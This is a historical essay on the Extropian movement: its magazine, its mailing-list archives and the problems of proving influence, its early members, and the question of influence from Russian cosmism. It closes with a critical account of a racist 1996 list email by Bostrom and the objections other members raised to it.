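# The Extropians: from transhumanism to the study of existential risk, and whether Russian cosmism was among their sources

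## Who were the Extropians, and what are transhumanism, existential risk and Russian cosmism?

The Extropians were a circle of technologists, philosophers and libertarians, most of them American, who gathered from 1988 around a small magazine called *Extropy* and from 1991 around an email list. They argued about how far technology could change human beings, including whether it could stop ageing, raise intelligence or move a mind into a computer. They called this outlook transhumanism. Participants including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial-intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote about how humanity might end, a subject now called existential risk.

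The texts of Russian cosmism predate the Extropians. The name covers a number of Russian thinkers, above all Nikolai Fedorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who around 1900 argued that humanity's task was to defeat death and settle space. The Extropians' programme is clearly similar, but this does not establish that they had any contact with cosmist ideas.

### The magazine, the list and the institute

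Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s, and moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity. According to *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan's (1995) cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, he met Tom Morrow there and the two began to work out their ideas together. Morrow was the pen name of Tom W. Bell, who supplied the word "extropy". Bell explained its origin on the list in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, posted as T0Morrow (1997). In January 1988 he was reading about the interpretation of entropy in terms of information, and he wanted a name for movement the other way, towards more information. "Negentropy" already had a narrow technical meaning, so he put "ex" in front of "tropy". He added that he could never prove nobody had joined the two before him.

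The word "extropy" got most of its meaning from More. More (1996) defined it in *The Extropian Principles*, the group's statement of shared values, as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other good things. Extropy in this sense can't be physically measured, and More (2003) wrote in *Principles of Extropy* that the word should be taken only as a metaphor, not as the name of a real force.

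The first issue of the magazine came out in 1988. In *Re: H. G. Wells*, More (2000) confirmed this date after another member of the list pointed out that he had typed 1989. The early issues mixed nanotechnology news with essays on monogamy, psychedelics and anarchy, according to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*, a page on a personal wiki. More signed as Max T. O'Connor up to issue 5 and as Max More from issue 6, following an Extropian custom of taking an upbeat new name as a first step in self-transformation. Issue 6 also carried his essay "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy", which Goertzel (2010), in his interview with More, dates to 1990.

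The movement stayed small. McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members in March 1995 and another 500 people on the list. The institute's office was an upstairs room in More's apartment in Marina del Rey, and More admitted that it was barely getting by. The movement strongly favoured free markets. More told McClellan that private owners would take better care of the oceans and the air than people did while both were common property. The institute had no official political philosophy, as Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* notes, but it drew many libertarians, people who want the state to do very little.

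Most of the dates below come from the Extropy Institute's own documents: its mission statement (More, 1997, *Extropy Institute*), its conference page (*Support our future*), and the closure letter by its last president (Vita-More, 2006, *Extropy Institute's Future*).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | More and Bell publish the first issue of *Extropy* |
| 1991 | The Extropians email list opens |
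| 1992 (1990 in a later account) | More and Bell found the Extropy Institute |
| 30 April to 1 May 1994 | Extro 1, Sunnyvale; main speaker the roboticist Hans Moravec |
| 17 to 18 June 1995 | Extro 2, Santa Monica; main speaker the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky |
| July 1996 | The list moves to a new server, and its posts begin to appear in an archive |
| September 1996 | Issue 17 of *Extropy*, the last on paper |
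| 9 to 10 August 1997 | Extro 3, San Jose; main speaker the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler |
| 7 to 8 August 1999 | Extro 4, Berkeley, on life extension and genetic engineering |
| 15 to 17 June 2001 | Extro 5, San Jose; main speaker the inventor Ray Kurzweil |
| 3 May 2006 | The institute announces its closure |

The institute's founding date is the least certain of these. More's 1997 statement gives 1992, Vita-More's letter gives 1990, and the writer for Reason counted seventeen years back from the closure, which would mean 1989. A notice headed "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches" appeared in issue 9 of the magazine, three issues after More's 1990 essay. At roughly two issues a year, that fits 1992 better than the earlier dates. The conference page also misprints the opening date of Extro 1 as 20 April. Whitaker (1994) gave the correct date, 30 April, in *Pre-Extro I conference party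 29 April 94*, which invited people to his house for the night before.

The printed magazine ended in the late 1990s. More (1996), in *Extropy #17 on ExI web site*, announced issue 17 on 12 September of that year, and six months later More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, told members that issue 18 would appear on the Web. The institute lasted until 2006, when its board voted unanimously to close it because it considered its mission "essentially completed". Vita-More announced this on extropy-chat, the successor to the original list.

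### The terms

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The word is older than the magazine. According to the *TRANSHUMANIST FAQ*, the biologist Julian Huxley used it as the title of an essay in the 1950s, and the futurist FM-2030 wrote in 1972 of the "transhuman" as a stage in evolution. One question on the programme of Extro 4 was whether doctors should use genetic engineering only to prevent and correct disease or also to improve healthy people. This is a good test of who holds the view, because a transhumanist sees no reason to limit genetic engineering to disease.

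Several of the Extropians' favourite technologies follow from this, including cryonics, the one they could already buy. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. While still a student at Oxford, More signed up with the American firm Alcor, and by McClellan's account he was the first person in Europe to do so. He later ran Alcor, according to the editors' note in an anthology by More and Vita-More. When a teacher called cryonics ghastly, More asked whether it was more ghastly than rotting in the ground or burning in an oven.

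Uploading, which means copying a mind from a brain into a computer, is more speculative. At a meeting in Culver City in 1995, McClellan talked to a young man who called himself Jay Prime Positive and was planning his life after uploading. He meant to spend most of his time in "dataspace" but to keep several bodies, at least one of them female, and several copies of himself. Which copy, if any, would be Jay is a question for the philosophy of personal identity, More's doctoral subject. More denied that the wish to upload showed contempt for the body. People would want new bodies, he said, and would only replace their brains "with something more effective".

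The singularity is a predicted point after which superhuman intelligence makes change too fast or strange to foresee. For example, a machine might design a cleverer machine in a year, which designs a still cleverer one in a month, and so on. A person living before the first step could say very little about the world after the tenth. The Extropians disagreed about the singularity. More's 1996 *Principles* attribute the expectation only to "some of us", and a panel at Extro 3 that included Minsky and Hanson was titled "AI Onset Panel: Continuity or Singularity?".

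The term "existential risk" belongs to the later research and means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would count. So would a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one, because it would permanently limit what people could become. A war that killed a hundred million people would be terrible, but it would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

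Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Suppose a government can spend money either on hospitals or on lowering the small chance of a plague that would kill everyone. Most people would compare the lives at stake today. A longtermist also counts everyone who could live in the thousands of years to come if the plague never happens, and for many longtermists this is enough to favor spending on the plague.

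Neither term occurs in the *Principles* of 1996, which give a different reason for thinking far ahead, namely that it suits "persons seeking an unlimited lifespan". The Extropians cared about the future partly because they expected to live in it. "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about," More told McClellan about the environment. "It's ourselves." Concern for one's own survival can lead to concern about human extinction, since a person who hopes to live forever would die in it too, but longtermists worry about extinction for a different reason.

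### Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and the name "cosmism"

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Moscow librarian and an Orthodox Christian who taught that humanity's "common task" was to bring every dead person back to life by science. He believed that people could not cure any social ill until they had dealt with death, and he took the resurrection of Christ as an example to follow in practice. The historian Asif Siddiqi describes the plan in his chapter of Betts and Smith (2016), *Science, Religion and Communism in Cold War Europe*. People would first master nature, including the weather and even the movement of the Earth. They would then travel to the Moon, the planets and the stars to recover the particles of the dead, which had scattered through the universe, and reassemble the bodies. The Earth could not hold all the generations at once, so the resurrected would settle other worlds. Because Fedorov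 allowed no one to opt out, Siddiqi thinks the plan can be read as totalitarian. It is an early case of immortalism, the view that science can and should defeat death, but Fedorov, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, held that the living cannot have immortality unless they also raise the dead. He published nothing in his lifetime. Two disciples published the first volume of *The Philosophy of the Common Task* three years after his death, in 480 copies, none of them for sale.

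Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a nearly deaf schoolteacher in the provincial town of Kaluga, published the first coherent mathematics of rocket flight into space in 1903. He explained his philosophical reasons for space travel mostly in booklets that he printed at his own expense from 1914. Hagemeister's *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* begins with the most practical reason: Tsiolkovsky feared that overpopulation, an asteroid, an explosion inside the Earth or the death of the Sun would end life here, and he wanted humans to emigrate so that the species would survive. He also believed that in space a selected and perfected humanity would eventually turn into immortal radiation, after eliminating all animals, most plants and "defective" people. Neither he nor Fedorov knew of a school called Russian cosmism. Siddiqi and Hagemeister both trace the term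 to about 1970, when it appeared in a Soviet encyclopaedia article on the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. In the late 1970s Svetlana Semenova and other Soviet scholars applied it to Fedorov's ideas, then added Tsiolkovsky, Vernadsky and others to the same tradition. By the 1990s cosmism had become a movement with a strong nationalist wing. Hagemeister calls the result a typical "invention of a tradition".

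Russian cosmism as a school is hardly older than the Extropians, and it was growing in Moscow and Kaluga while More and Bell published their magazine. But Fedorov's own writings were available in English. The encyclopaedia's bibliography includes a translated extract in a 1965 anthology, a 1979 introduction by George M. Young, and a 1990 volume of selected works.

### The two questions

The Extropians may have linked transhumanism to thought about existential risk. The conference programmes list Hanson on the singularity panel in 1997, Bostrom as a speaker at Extro 4 for the World Transhumanist Association, and Yudkowsky on a 2001 panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". These records show who appeared at the conferences, but they do not prove that an argument passed from one person to another, or that Bostrom and Yudkowsky would not have reached the same conclusions without the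 Extropians. Establishing either would require dated posts, articles and footnotes, and some idea of what people outside the circle were already writing about extinction.

The other question is whether cosmism reached the Extropians at all. The supposed link between Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky shows why such claims of influence need checking. Tsiolkovsky's autobiography, printed after his death, says he met Fedorov in a Moscow library where Fedorov worked in the 1870s. Later writers turned this into a friendship in which Fedorov interested the boy in space, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls Fedorov his "teacher-mentor". Siddiqi checked the handwritten draft and found that Tsiolkovsky only "noticed" one of the library's employees; the word "met" was added in the printed text. Siddiqi found no evidence that the two ever spoke, and cited Tsiolkovsky's own statement that Jules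 Verne first got him thinking about rockets. Hagemeister also doubts, on grounds of doctrine, that Tsiolkovsky was Fedorov's disciple. Fedorov wanted to bring every dead person back to life, whereas Tsiolkovsky thought death an illusion, because the atoms that make up a person live on in other beings.

If resemblance misled historians about two men who had been in the same reading room, it is even weaker evidence of influence on Californians a century later. If an Extropian had read Fedorov before forming his own views, that would be evidence of influence, but calling Fedorov a forerunner after coming across him later would be precursor naming. Only the date of the reference can distinguish the two.

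## Which records of the magazine and the list survive, and what can they prove?

Every issue of *Extropy* survives, and anyone can read the scans. The list's public archive begins only in July 1996, so the evidence for the previous five years, when the founders were still settling what they believed, is mostly the magazine and a few fragments of email.

### The seventeen issues

The full run of *Extropy* took years to assemble. In *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, Deku-shrub (2017) wrote on the forum LessWrong that a transhumanist wiki now had most of the early issues. Phil Goetz later replied that he had scanned seven issues himself, "which leaves only #2 missing". Giulio Prisco, who joined the list in the 1990s, has since reported in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that scans of all seventeen issues are available.

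Some of those scans are only images of pages, so a keyword search misses their contents without warning, and the only way to check them is to read them. Others, such as the Internet Archive's copy of issue 10, have machine-read text, but English text-recognition software is most likely to misread unfamiliar foreign surnames. Indexes made by hand also contain errors. For example, Reboil gives the magazine's first year as 1988 in one line and 1998 in another.

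A printed issue gives a rough date for a text and shows what More was willing to publish. It provides little evidence of what the contributors read but left out. The magazine also preserves a little of the early email. Hanson's piece on "nanarchy" (policing by tiny robots), which *Extropy* printed in 1994, was part of an email debate with Drexler and others, according to his own list, *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*.

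### The list before July 1996

More told a subscriber on 3 August 1996 that "there is no archive for the first five years of the list," meaning a public archive. Eight days later he wrote that he had almost all the postings himself, mostly on floppy disks.

The list was private from the start. Perry Metzger set it up and soon handed it over to others. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, recalled that subscribers needed the author's permission to forward a post. Creating a public archive would therefore mean asking many people for permission or angering them, and Freeman concluded that "anything of value that happened on that list is essentially lost". A post of June 2000, whose sender's name is missing from the surviving copy, describes a stricter rule, that members agreed not even to store each other's messages without permission. The sender thought the rule was meant to stop people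 censoring themselves. In 1996, More had given a similar reason, that members wanted some confidence that their views would not get back to their employers.

Until June 1999, Yudkowsky thought the list began in 1996. Then another member, Harvey Newstrom, told him that it had once been for paying members only and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky answered largely in capitals, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria, and said he would have to shoot the culprit. Max More told him the same day to relax, saying that he himself had practically everything and believed at least a couple of other people did too.

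More could not remember in that message whether the list had begun in 1991 or 1992. Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first Bitcoin payment, wrote in an August 1996 post that he had joined in August 1991, so the list began in 1991.

So the early posts had not been destroyed by 1999, but they stayed private because releasing them was a lot of work. Hanson (1996), in *Old Extropians Archives*, had many megabytes of his own and suggested that one volunteer collect everyone's files and permissions. A program would then delete the posts of anyone who had not agreed, along with other people's quotations from them. The idea appealed to More, but two weeks later More (1996), in *Extropians list archives*, was still asking who had volunteered. Finney, whom Prisco quotes, wrote in 2006 that much of the early discussion was lost and might be impossible to restore.

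At least one digest from the list's private years is now on the website diyhpl.us. It contains posts from the end of July 1993, including one by Finney about John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment on whether a computer that manipulates Chinese symbols understands Chinese. No complete set of posts from 1991 to 1996 appears to be public.

Other fragments survive because somebody quoted or forwarded them. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, sent a report on the list's traffic to Cypherpunks, a list about cryptography and privacy that did keep an archive. Finney, rereading his old mail in 1996, noted that an early version of the Extropian Principles had "Cooperative Diversity" instead of "Spontaneous Order" and "Intelligent Technology". Damien Sullivan, posting as The Low Willow (1996), in *META*, listed the subjects of a megabyte of unread mail from three years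 earlier, reckoning that this "won't really violate the closed list policy". One of them was "Will Jupiter Brains consider us lunch?" A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. So by about the end of 1993 somebody on the list had asked whether vastly superior machines would be a danger to people, but we can't tell from the subject line alone who asked or what anyone answered.

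The Extropians list was also busy in these years, and for most of 1993 it carried more posts a day than Cypherpunks did. The public archive begins after five years of argument, so an idea that first appears there may have been raised before.

### The public archive and its copies

The archive that opened in July 1996 sat on a server that blocked search engines, so for years web searches did not find its posts. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had been on the list, made a mirror that search engines could index. The mirror includes posts from 1996 and 1997, and More gave out the address of the open archive in messages from the summer of 1996. By the time Dai made the mirror, some people on LessWrong mistakenly believed that everything before 1998 was private.

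The diyhpl.us site holds two versions of at least part of the archive, which are worth comparing. More's reply to Yudkowsky, for example, is the same in both, but some posts are missing text. In the copy of the 1996 *Principles*, a sentence breaks off after "Seeking biological and neurological", the section headings are missing, and the title of a book by the philosopher Paul Churchland is cut short. A search of that copy won't find a name that appeared only in the missing text.

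Message dates can also be wrong. *Extropians By Subject*, the index to 1,633 messages from around August 2000, lists dates from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because a few senders had set their computer clocks wrong. Researchers should therefore check any important date against the replies and the messages before and after it.

The easiest way to read the list's archives is now a searchable interface that its maker announced on LessWrong. It first covered about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and the later addition of extropy-chat brought the total to 256,000. Readers can browse by author, thread, keyword tag or clusters of similar messages. There may be a gap in the records before October 2003, when the official archive of extropy-chat starts. One veteran of both lists puts the gap at about a year and a half, but Prisco dates the older archive to 1996–2003,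 which would make the gap much shorter.

An archived post is good evidence of who wrote what and when, but not of who read it, and some people read the list for years and rarely wrote. Posters also knew that strangers could read their messages. In *Writing for the Future*, Finney (2004) reminded the others that more people might read their words in the far future than in the present. People who write with that in mind may be more guarded than the members of the private list were.

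### Four grades of evidence

The best evidence of influence is a writer quoting a work or arguing with it, which shows that the writer knew at least part of the text by a certain date. The 1996 *Principles* quote the physicist Freeman Dyson calling humanity "a magnificent beginning but not the final word", and their reading list includes his book *Infinite in All Directions*. Max More clearly knew of Dyson's work by then. It is harder to tell whether Dyson changed More's mind about anything, because people often quote an author for putting well what they already think, and some take the quotation from another book. The evidence is much stronger if the writer reports a change of mind or adopts an unusual argument step by step.

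Naming a thinker as a forerunner is weaker evidence. One thread in the index for August 2000 is titled "Nietzsche (transhumanist philosopher)". Whoever chose the title had heard of Nietzsche and saw a likeness, but could have learned enough for that from an encyclopaedia entry. Unless an earlier document shows that this person had read Nietzsche, the title counts only as naming a precursor.

Another kind of evidence is the unattributed echo, where a phrase or idea resembles an earlier one and the writer gives no source. The *Principles* predict "a graduation from Earth — the cradle of human and transhuman intelligence". This sounds like Tsiolkovsky's remark that the Earth is the cradle of reason but that nobody can live in a cradle forever. More may have had it in mind, but the remark had long been a commonplace among space enthusiasts, so he could have picked it up without reading Tsiolkovsky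 or even knowing whose it was. An echo is a reason to look for better evidence. The rarer the shared wording, the stronger the evidence, and a shared idea without shared wording is the weakest, since two people who both want to abolish death will think of many of the same things.

The lowest grade of evidence is no trace at all. It can count against influence, but how much depends on what else one would expect to find.

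### What silence can show

Any argument from silence depends on a guess about how likely a mention would have been. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain Extropian had read Fedorov, and that nobody who hadn't read him would mention him. If a reader of Fedorov had a 90 per cent chance of leaving a mention in the surviving posts, finding none lowers the probability that this Extropian had read him to about 9 per cent. If the chance of leaving a mention was only 10 per cent, finding none lowers that probability to about 47 per cent.

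An omission is therefore the strongest evidence of ignorance when the writer had good reason to mention the subject. If someone writes a history of transhumanist ideas, or joins a long discussion of whether science could raise the dead, and never mentions Fedorov, that is fairly good evidence that they didn't know about him. His absence from a list of recommended books is weaker evidence. More chose the books in the *Principles* because they "express Extropian ideas", and the same document rejects religious dogma, so he might well have left out Fedorov, an Orthodox Christian, even if he had read him.

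So few posts from before July 1996 are available to search that the absence of a mention in those years proves little. These are also the years that matter most for the founders. A book that More read in 1989 could have shaped the *Principles* without ever coming up on the public list, while a mention from 1999 is too late to show where his ideas began. The magazine fills part of the gap, but there is no record of what people said to each other at parties and conferences, or of the books they read and never cited.

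Russian names are also hard to search for. English writers spell Fedorov's name Fedorov, Fyodorov or Federov, and Tsiolkovsky's can end in -sky, -ski or -skii. A post might refer to "that Russian librarian" without naming him. A search can also return results about other people, since Fedorov is a common surname.

A search of the subject lines in the list's index for August 2000 finds nothing for "cosmism", Tsiolkovsky or any of the three spellings of Fedorov, but this does not show that nobody discussed cosmism that month. The same search finds nothing for "Drexler", although he had been the main speaker at Extro 3 and several of the month's threads are about nanotechnology. It also finds nothing for "Yudkowsky", a member of the list. Four subject lines contain his first name, but the only one that gives his surname spells it "Yudkowski". Fedorov's name could also have been misspelled.

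Subject lines are also a poor guide to what messages contain, because people often change the topic without changing the title. The threads called "Immortalist Book" and the one on Nietzsche might mention Fedorov, but only reading the messages would show it. The archive does contain posts that name cosmists, and this search of subject lines found none of them.

A better search would cover the full text of every month, in more than one copy, and would try every spelling along with phrases such as "common task" and "raise the dead". It would also include a few names that the Extropians certainly knew, such as Drexler, to check that the method finds names that are there. If that search found no mention of cosmism, it would be good evidence that cosmism was not a regular topic on the public list. It would be much weaker evidence about what any one member had read, and almost no evidence about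 the years when the list was private.

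## Who met through the Extropians, and when did each arrive?

Max More and Robin Hanson were both writing for *Extropy* by about the start of 1992. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky came later and never wrote for the magazine. Their earliest known posts to the list date from August and November 1996. By then the movement already had written doctrines in More's *Extropian Principles*, which he had revised to version 2.6.

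### More and Hanson in the magazine

More was 23 or 24, and either already a doctoral student in Los Angeles or about to become one, when he and Tom Bell published the first issue in 1988. He told McClellan that as a boy in Bristol he read *X-Men* comics and drew rocket boots, and that he later discovered science fiction, anarchism, free-market economics and life extension, which all seemed to him to be about overcoming limits. Reboil's index starts with issue 2, which has a column of nanotechnology news by More and his review of Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

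Hanson's first article, "Idea Futures: Encouraging an Honest Consensus", is in issue 8. Issue 6 dates from 1990, and Neural's library record *Extropy n.2* dates issue 10 to 1993, so issue 8 probably came out in late 1991 or early 1992. Hanson was then about 32 and working on artificial intelligence at NASA. He proposed a market in which people bet on disputed questions. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if a scientific claim proves true. If the ticket trades at 30 cents, the bettors together give the claim a 30 per cent chance, and anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price. By issue 16 another contributor was reporting on idea futures on the Web.

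Hanson also wrote for issues 12, 13 and 14, on subjects from wormhole warfare to the economics of uploading, and in March 1995 McClellan ranked him first among the magazine's thinkers. He had joined the list before its archive became public. On 26 July 1996, the archive's second day, Hanson, by then at Caltech, answered More's posting of the *Principles*. He wondered how many subscribers really shared More's attitudes and mentioned that he had "posted before" about his surveys of their personality types and birth order. He guessed that they shared technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future, and suggested testing this against a control group of non-Extropians.

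### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the list

Bostrom's earliest known post to the list dates from 13 August 1996, when he was 23 and a student in London. According to Bostrom's *CV*, he started a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics that year. He signed the post Niklas, switched to Nicholas before the end of the month and later settled on Nick, so a search for "Nick Bostrom" misses his first posts. He may have posted earlier, because the public archive had begun less than three weeks before.

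Bostrom was writing about a paper by Hanson. NASA scientists had announced six days earlier that a meteorite from Mars might contain traces of life, and Hanson argued that life elsewhere would be bad news for humanity's prospects. Bostrom told every transhumanist to read the paper. He also calculated the chance that two civilisations would overlap in time, so that one could detect the other. If one sends signals for *t* years, the other listens for *T* years, and either might arise at any time in a span of five billion years, he put the chance at (*t* + *T*) divided by five billion. With 50 years for each, that is one in 50 million. We could therefore learn little from hearing nothing unless we could pick up signals from a vast number of planets, and he asked whether anybody knew how many we could.

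Less than three hours later, Hanson (1996) replied in *The Great Filter* that this was a good point, "which I have added, citing you". Nine days later Bostrom had read the new version and called it one of the most stimulating transhumanist documents he knew. When he criticised a passage from the older draft, Hanson answered that his views had "changed greatly" since then. The exchange is fairly direct evidence of how the list could help its members. A student with no publications in the field got an argument into an older researcher's paper in an afternoon, and both went on revising.

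Yudkowsky was born on 11 September 1979, according to *PS* (Yudkowsky, 1999), where he offered his father as a witness to the date. He was 17 when, on 18 November 1996, he announced in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) two web pages that he thought would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". "Staring Into The Singularity" urged readers to reach the singularity as fast as possible. "Algernon's Law" held that any simple enhancement of the human mind must carry a net evolutionary disadvantage, but also offered a practical guide to raising intelligence.

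Yudkowsky was soon scolding the other members. Some of them had talked about contacting a man who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, but nobody had done it, so Yudkowsky wrote to him. In the copy he sent to the list, *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he wrote that the concept of actually doing something was apparently foreign to the others. Two days later he proposed a form letter to introduce the public to the singularity, and Finney replied that the word came from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

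Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, quotes Anders Sandberg, a student in Stockholm, protesting that there was no more real support for the singularity than for the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. Sandberg wanted to see a well-researched paper. Yudkowsky answered the critics on 2 December, demanding to know what "my good Lyle and More" had done. In the same message, he wrote that a dose of Prozac had switched off his creative abilities, so he was on the list to publicise his work until he could do more of it. He expected to leave the list shortly, but was still posting in August 1999.

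Bostrom himself writes about the list with much less enthusiasm. In *Apology for an Old Email*, a statement of January 2023, he recalls it as a forum to which he "occasionally posted" for a few years while a student in London. That understates his involvement in the summer of 1996. In one post that August, he described the transhumanist movement as a boiling kettle and saw in the steam "a mighty spirit in the process of formation". He also drafted a statement of principles for the movement. In *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, he thanks More, Sandberg and ten or so others for their comments, so More had read at least one of his drafts.

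### Posters, authors and speakers

Retellings often group famous Extropians together, usually mixing people who argued on the mailing list for years with people who once gave a talk. The table separates these roles, and a dash means only that evidence is lacking.

| Person | Earliest dated trace | Issues of *Extropy* written for | On the list | Extro conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max More | 1988 | Nearly all | Yes | Organiser |
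| Hal Finney | August 1991, joins the list | 10, 12 | Yes | – |
| Robin Hanson | Issue 8, about 1991–92 | 8, 12, 13, 14 | Yes | 1997 |
| Hans Moravec | Issue 9, about 1992 | 9, 10 | – | 1994 |
| Eric Drexler | Issue 12, 1994 | 12, 15 | Uncertain | 1997 |
| Nick Szabo | Issue 12, 1994 | 12, 13, 15, 16 | Yes | 2001 |
| Marvin Minsky | June 1995 | – | – | 1995, 1997 |
| Nick Bostrom | 13 August 1996 | – | Yes | 1999 |
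| Anders Sandberg | August 1996 | – | Yes | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 18 November 1996 | – | Yes | 2001 |
| Ray Kurzweil | June 2001 | – | – | 2001 |
| Wei Dai | No date | – | Yes | – |
| Julian Assange | No date | – | By one recollection | – |

Finney was a regular who wrote on electronic cash for issue 10 and was still posting in the 2000s. Szabo wrote more for the magazine, including an early article on smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically. According to CryptoCoinsNews' *The Extropian Roots of Bitcoin*, participants remember both men and Wei Dai in the list's technical discussions of cryptography. Those recollections are undated and Dai does not appear in the magazine's index, so the year he arrived is uncertain. Sandberg's arrival is easier to date. When Hanson answered Bostrom on 13 August 1996, he took up a point that "Anders" had made, and by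 December Sandberg was calling his own complaint about the singularity bi-monthly.

Moravec and Drexler first influenced the Extropians through their books, which the magazine reviewed. Moravec then contributed two articles, "Time Travel and Computing" and "Pigs in Cyberspace". Drexler joined Hanson, Finney and Szabo in the email debate on robot policing, so he was more than a visiting speaker, but one debate doesn't show that he read the list regularly.

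Marvin Minsky spoke at two conferences and wrote nothing for the magazine. People invite speakers for their fame as well as their views, so he counts as a guest unless someone finds posts he wrote to the list. The same goes for Kurzweil, whose talk in 2001 came five years after the last printed issue. The evidence for Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, is one sentence in CryptoCoinsNews, where Giulio Prisco recalls that he "lurked, and occasionally participated". Prisco was on the list himself and may well be right, but he cites no message.

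### How people argued

Over roughly its first eight years, the list's public archive averages about 45 messages a day, and few people can have read them all. In a post arguing against himself, Bostrom told "Niklas" that he had no right to judge the list's quality because he didn't read most people's messages.

New subscribers got a file of rules, which the list's manager, David McFadzean, reposted in October 1996. The rules set out a private legal code, though they don't mention anyone approving posts in advance, and Bostrom's *Apology* calls the list unmoderated. A subscriber with a grievance could make a formal complaint, the list administrator acted as judge, and an adjudicator heard appeals. Anyone who answered an insult in public, even to defend his honour, also broke the rules. Bell had published an essay called "Privately Produced Law" in issue 7, and the list was a small working example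 of such law.

The file also discouraged debate about the basics, although disagreements on the list were "often quite lively". Anyone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect others to refute and then ignore them. In one passage, Finney told newcomers to read a handful of books first. He said that Extropians were not dogmatists, but that people who rejected the Extropian principles probably wouldn't benefit from the discussion. In practice, subscribers could criticise the singularity, as Sandberg and More did, but it would have been much harder to get a hearing for giving up advanced technology altogether.

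In September 1998 Hanson asked the list to concentrate on what Vinge had claimed about the "singularity", because people had been using the word to mean different things. He also passed on Vinge's replies. Hanson and More both objected to Vinge's prediction of extremely fast progress once superhuman intelligence existed. Vinge referred More to an answer he had already given Bostrom. Bostrom had his own account, in which uploading and nanotechnology would bring the change. Hanson set it aside because he thought Vinge had disowned it, but Vinge then said he hadn't. Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle," and concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow superhumans.

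Yudkowsky, just 19, had kept offering a theory of his own. On 11 September Hanson remarked that he should probably stop responding to Yudkowsky, and a week later he criticized the argument on the page Yudkowsky had announced in 1996. The argument starts from the observation that computer speeds double about every two years. Once computers as intelligent as people do the research, the next doubling takes two years. The computers then run twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series of doublings ends after four years.

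Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the pace of computing. He also did not expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied within three hours that the passage only illustrated positive feedback, and that with enough computing power and a Manhattan Project he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years. That evening he posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the singularity appears to each man according to his profession. Hanson, the economist, sees change at "a rapid but knowable pace", Yudkowsky sees the foundations of the world torn down, and in the last verse "they are still debating".

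By September 1998 all four men had taken part in the same debate, and Hanson at least was reading the other three closely. In this exchange, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were mostly answering Vinge and Hanson rather than each other.

Members also met in person. The programmes place Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky at three different Extro conferences, which does not prove that all three ever attended together. The organisers wanted people from neighbouring circles to come, and Chislenko (1996), in *CONF/ORG*, asked the Cypherpunks list which other events for cryptographers, libertarians or life-extensionists might clash with Extro 3. Some guests dressed as space colonists, according to *The Subculture*, a later history. Between conferences there were local gatherings, such as the Culver City meeting that McClellan attended, and three Extropians shared a house in Sunnyvale they called the Exclave. In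 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More met online to debate AI. "We've known each other for decades," Vita-More told the others, as quoted in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), and added that they were not aligned.

### Bostrom's email of August 1996

Four weeks into the public archive, an argument about tone led Bostrom to post the message for which many people now know the list. David Musick had written that people who kept their limitations would ultimately cease to exist because of them. Another subscriber, whom More quotes in a reply of 20 August, complained that this sounded threatening. Musick (1996), in *Offending People's Minds*, answered that he was against personal insults but that it was sometimes good to state an idea bluntly.

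Bostrom agreed. He wrote that he liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking, and that the more repugnant a true statement sounded, the more it appealed to him. His example was the sentence that black people are more stupid than white people. He said he thought it was true, because he believed black people probably had a lower average IQ than mankind in general, and that he did not dislike them. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, which he spelled out using a racial slur. He concluded that he and many others on the list would appreciate such bluntness, but that it might not work on outsiders.

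The archive dates this message 24 August, but two replies to it are dated 23 August, so Bostrom's computer clock was probably a day fast. In the first reply, Sarah Marr told him that "stupid" was too emotive a word for any objective statement, and worried about the damage to Extropianism as a whole. Fred Moulton objected to using the sentence as an example of a truth, and suggested that people who wanted to practise offensive truths should start with some about themselves. A week later Eric Watt Forste wrote that anyone who insisted on easily misunderstood language would get trouble, but he had no problem with freeing such claims about "the statistics of human psychology" from their emotional baggage.

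These replies show that members objected quickly, mainly to the wording and the harm it could do to the movement. Of the three, only Moulton questioned whether the statement should be called true. The rules against fighting and insults covered quarrels between subscribers and did little to protect people who were not there.

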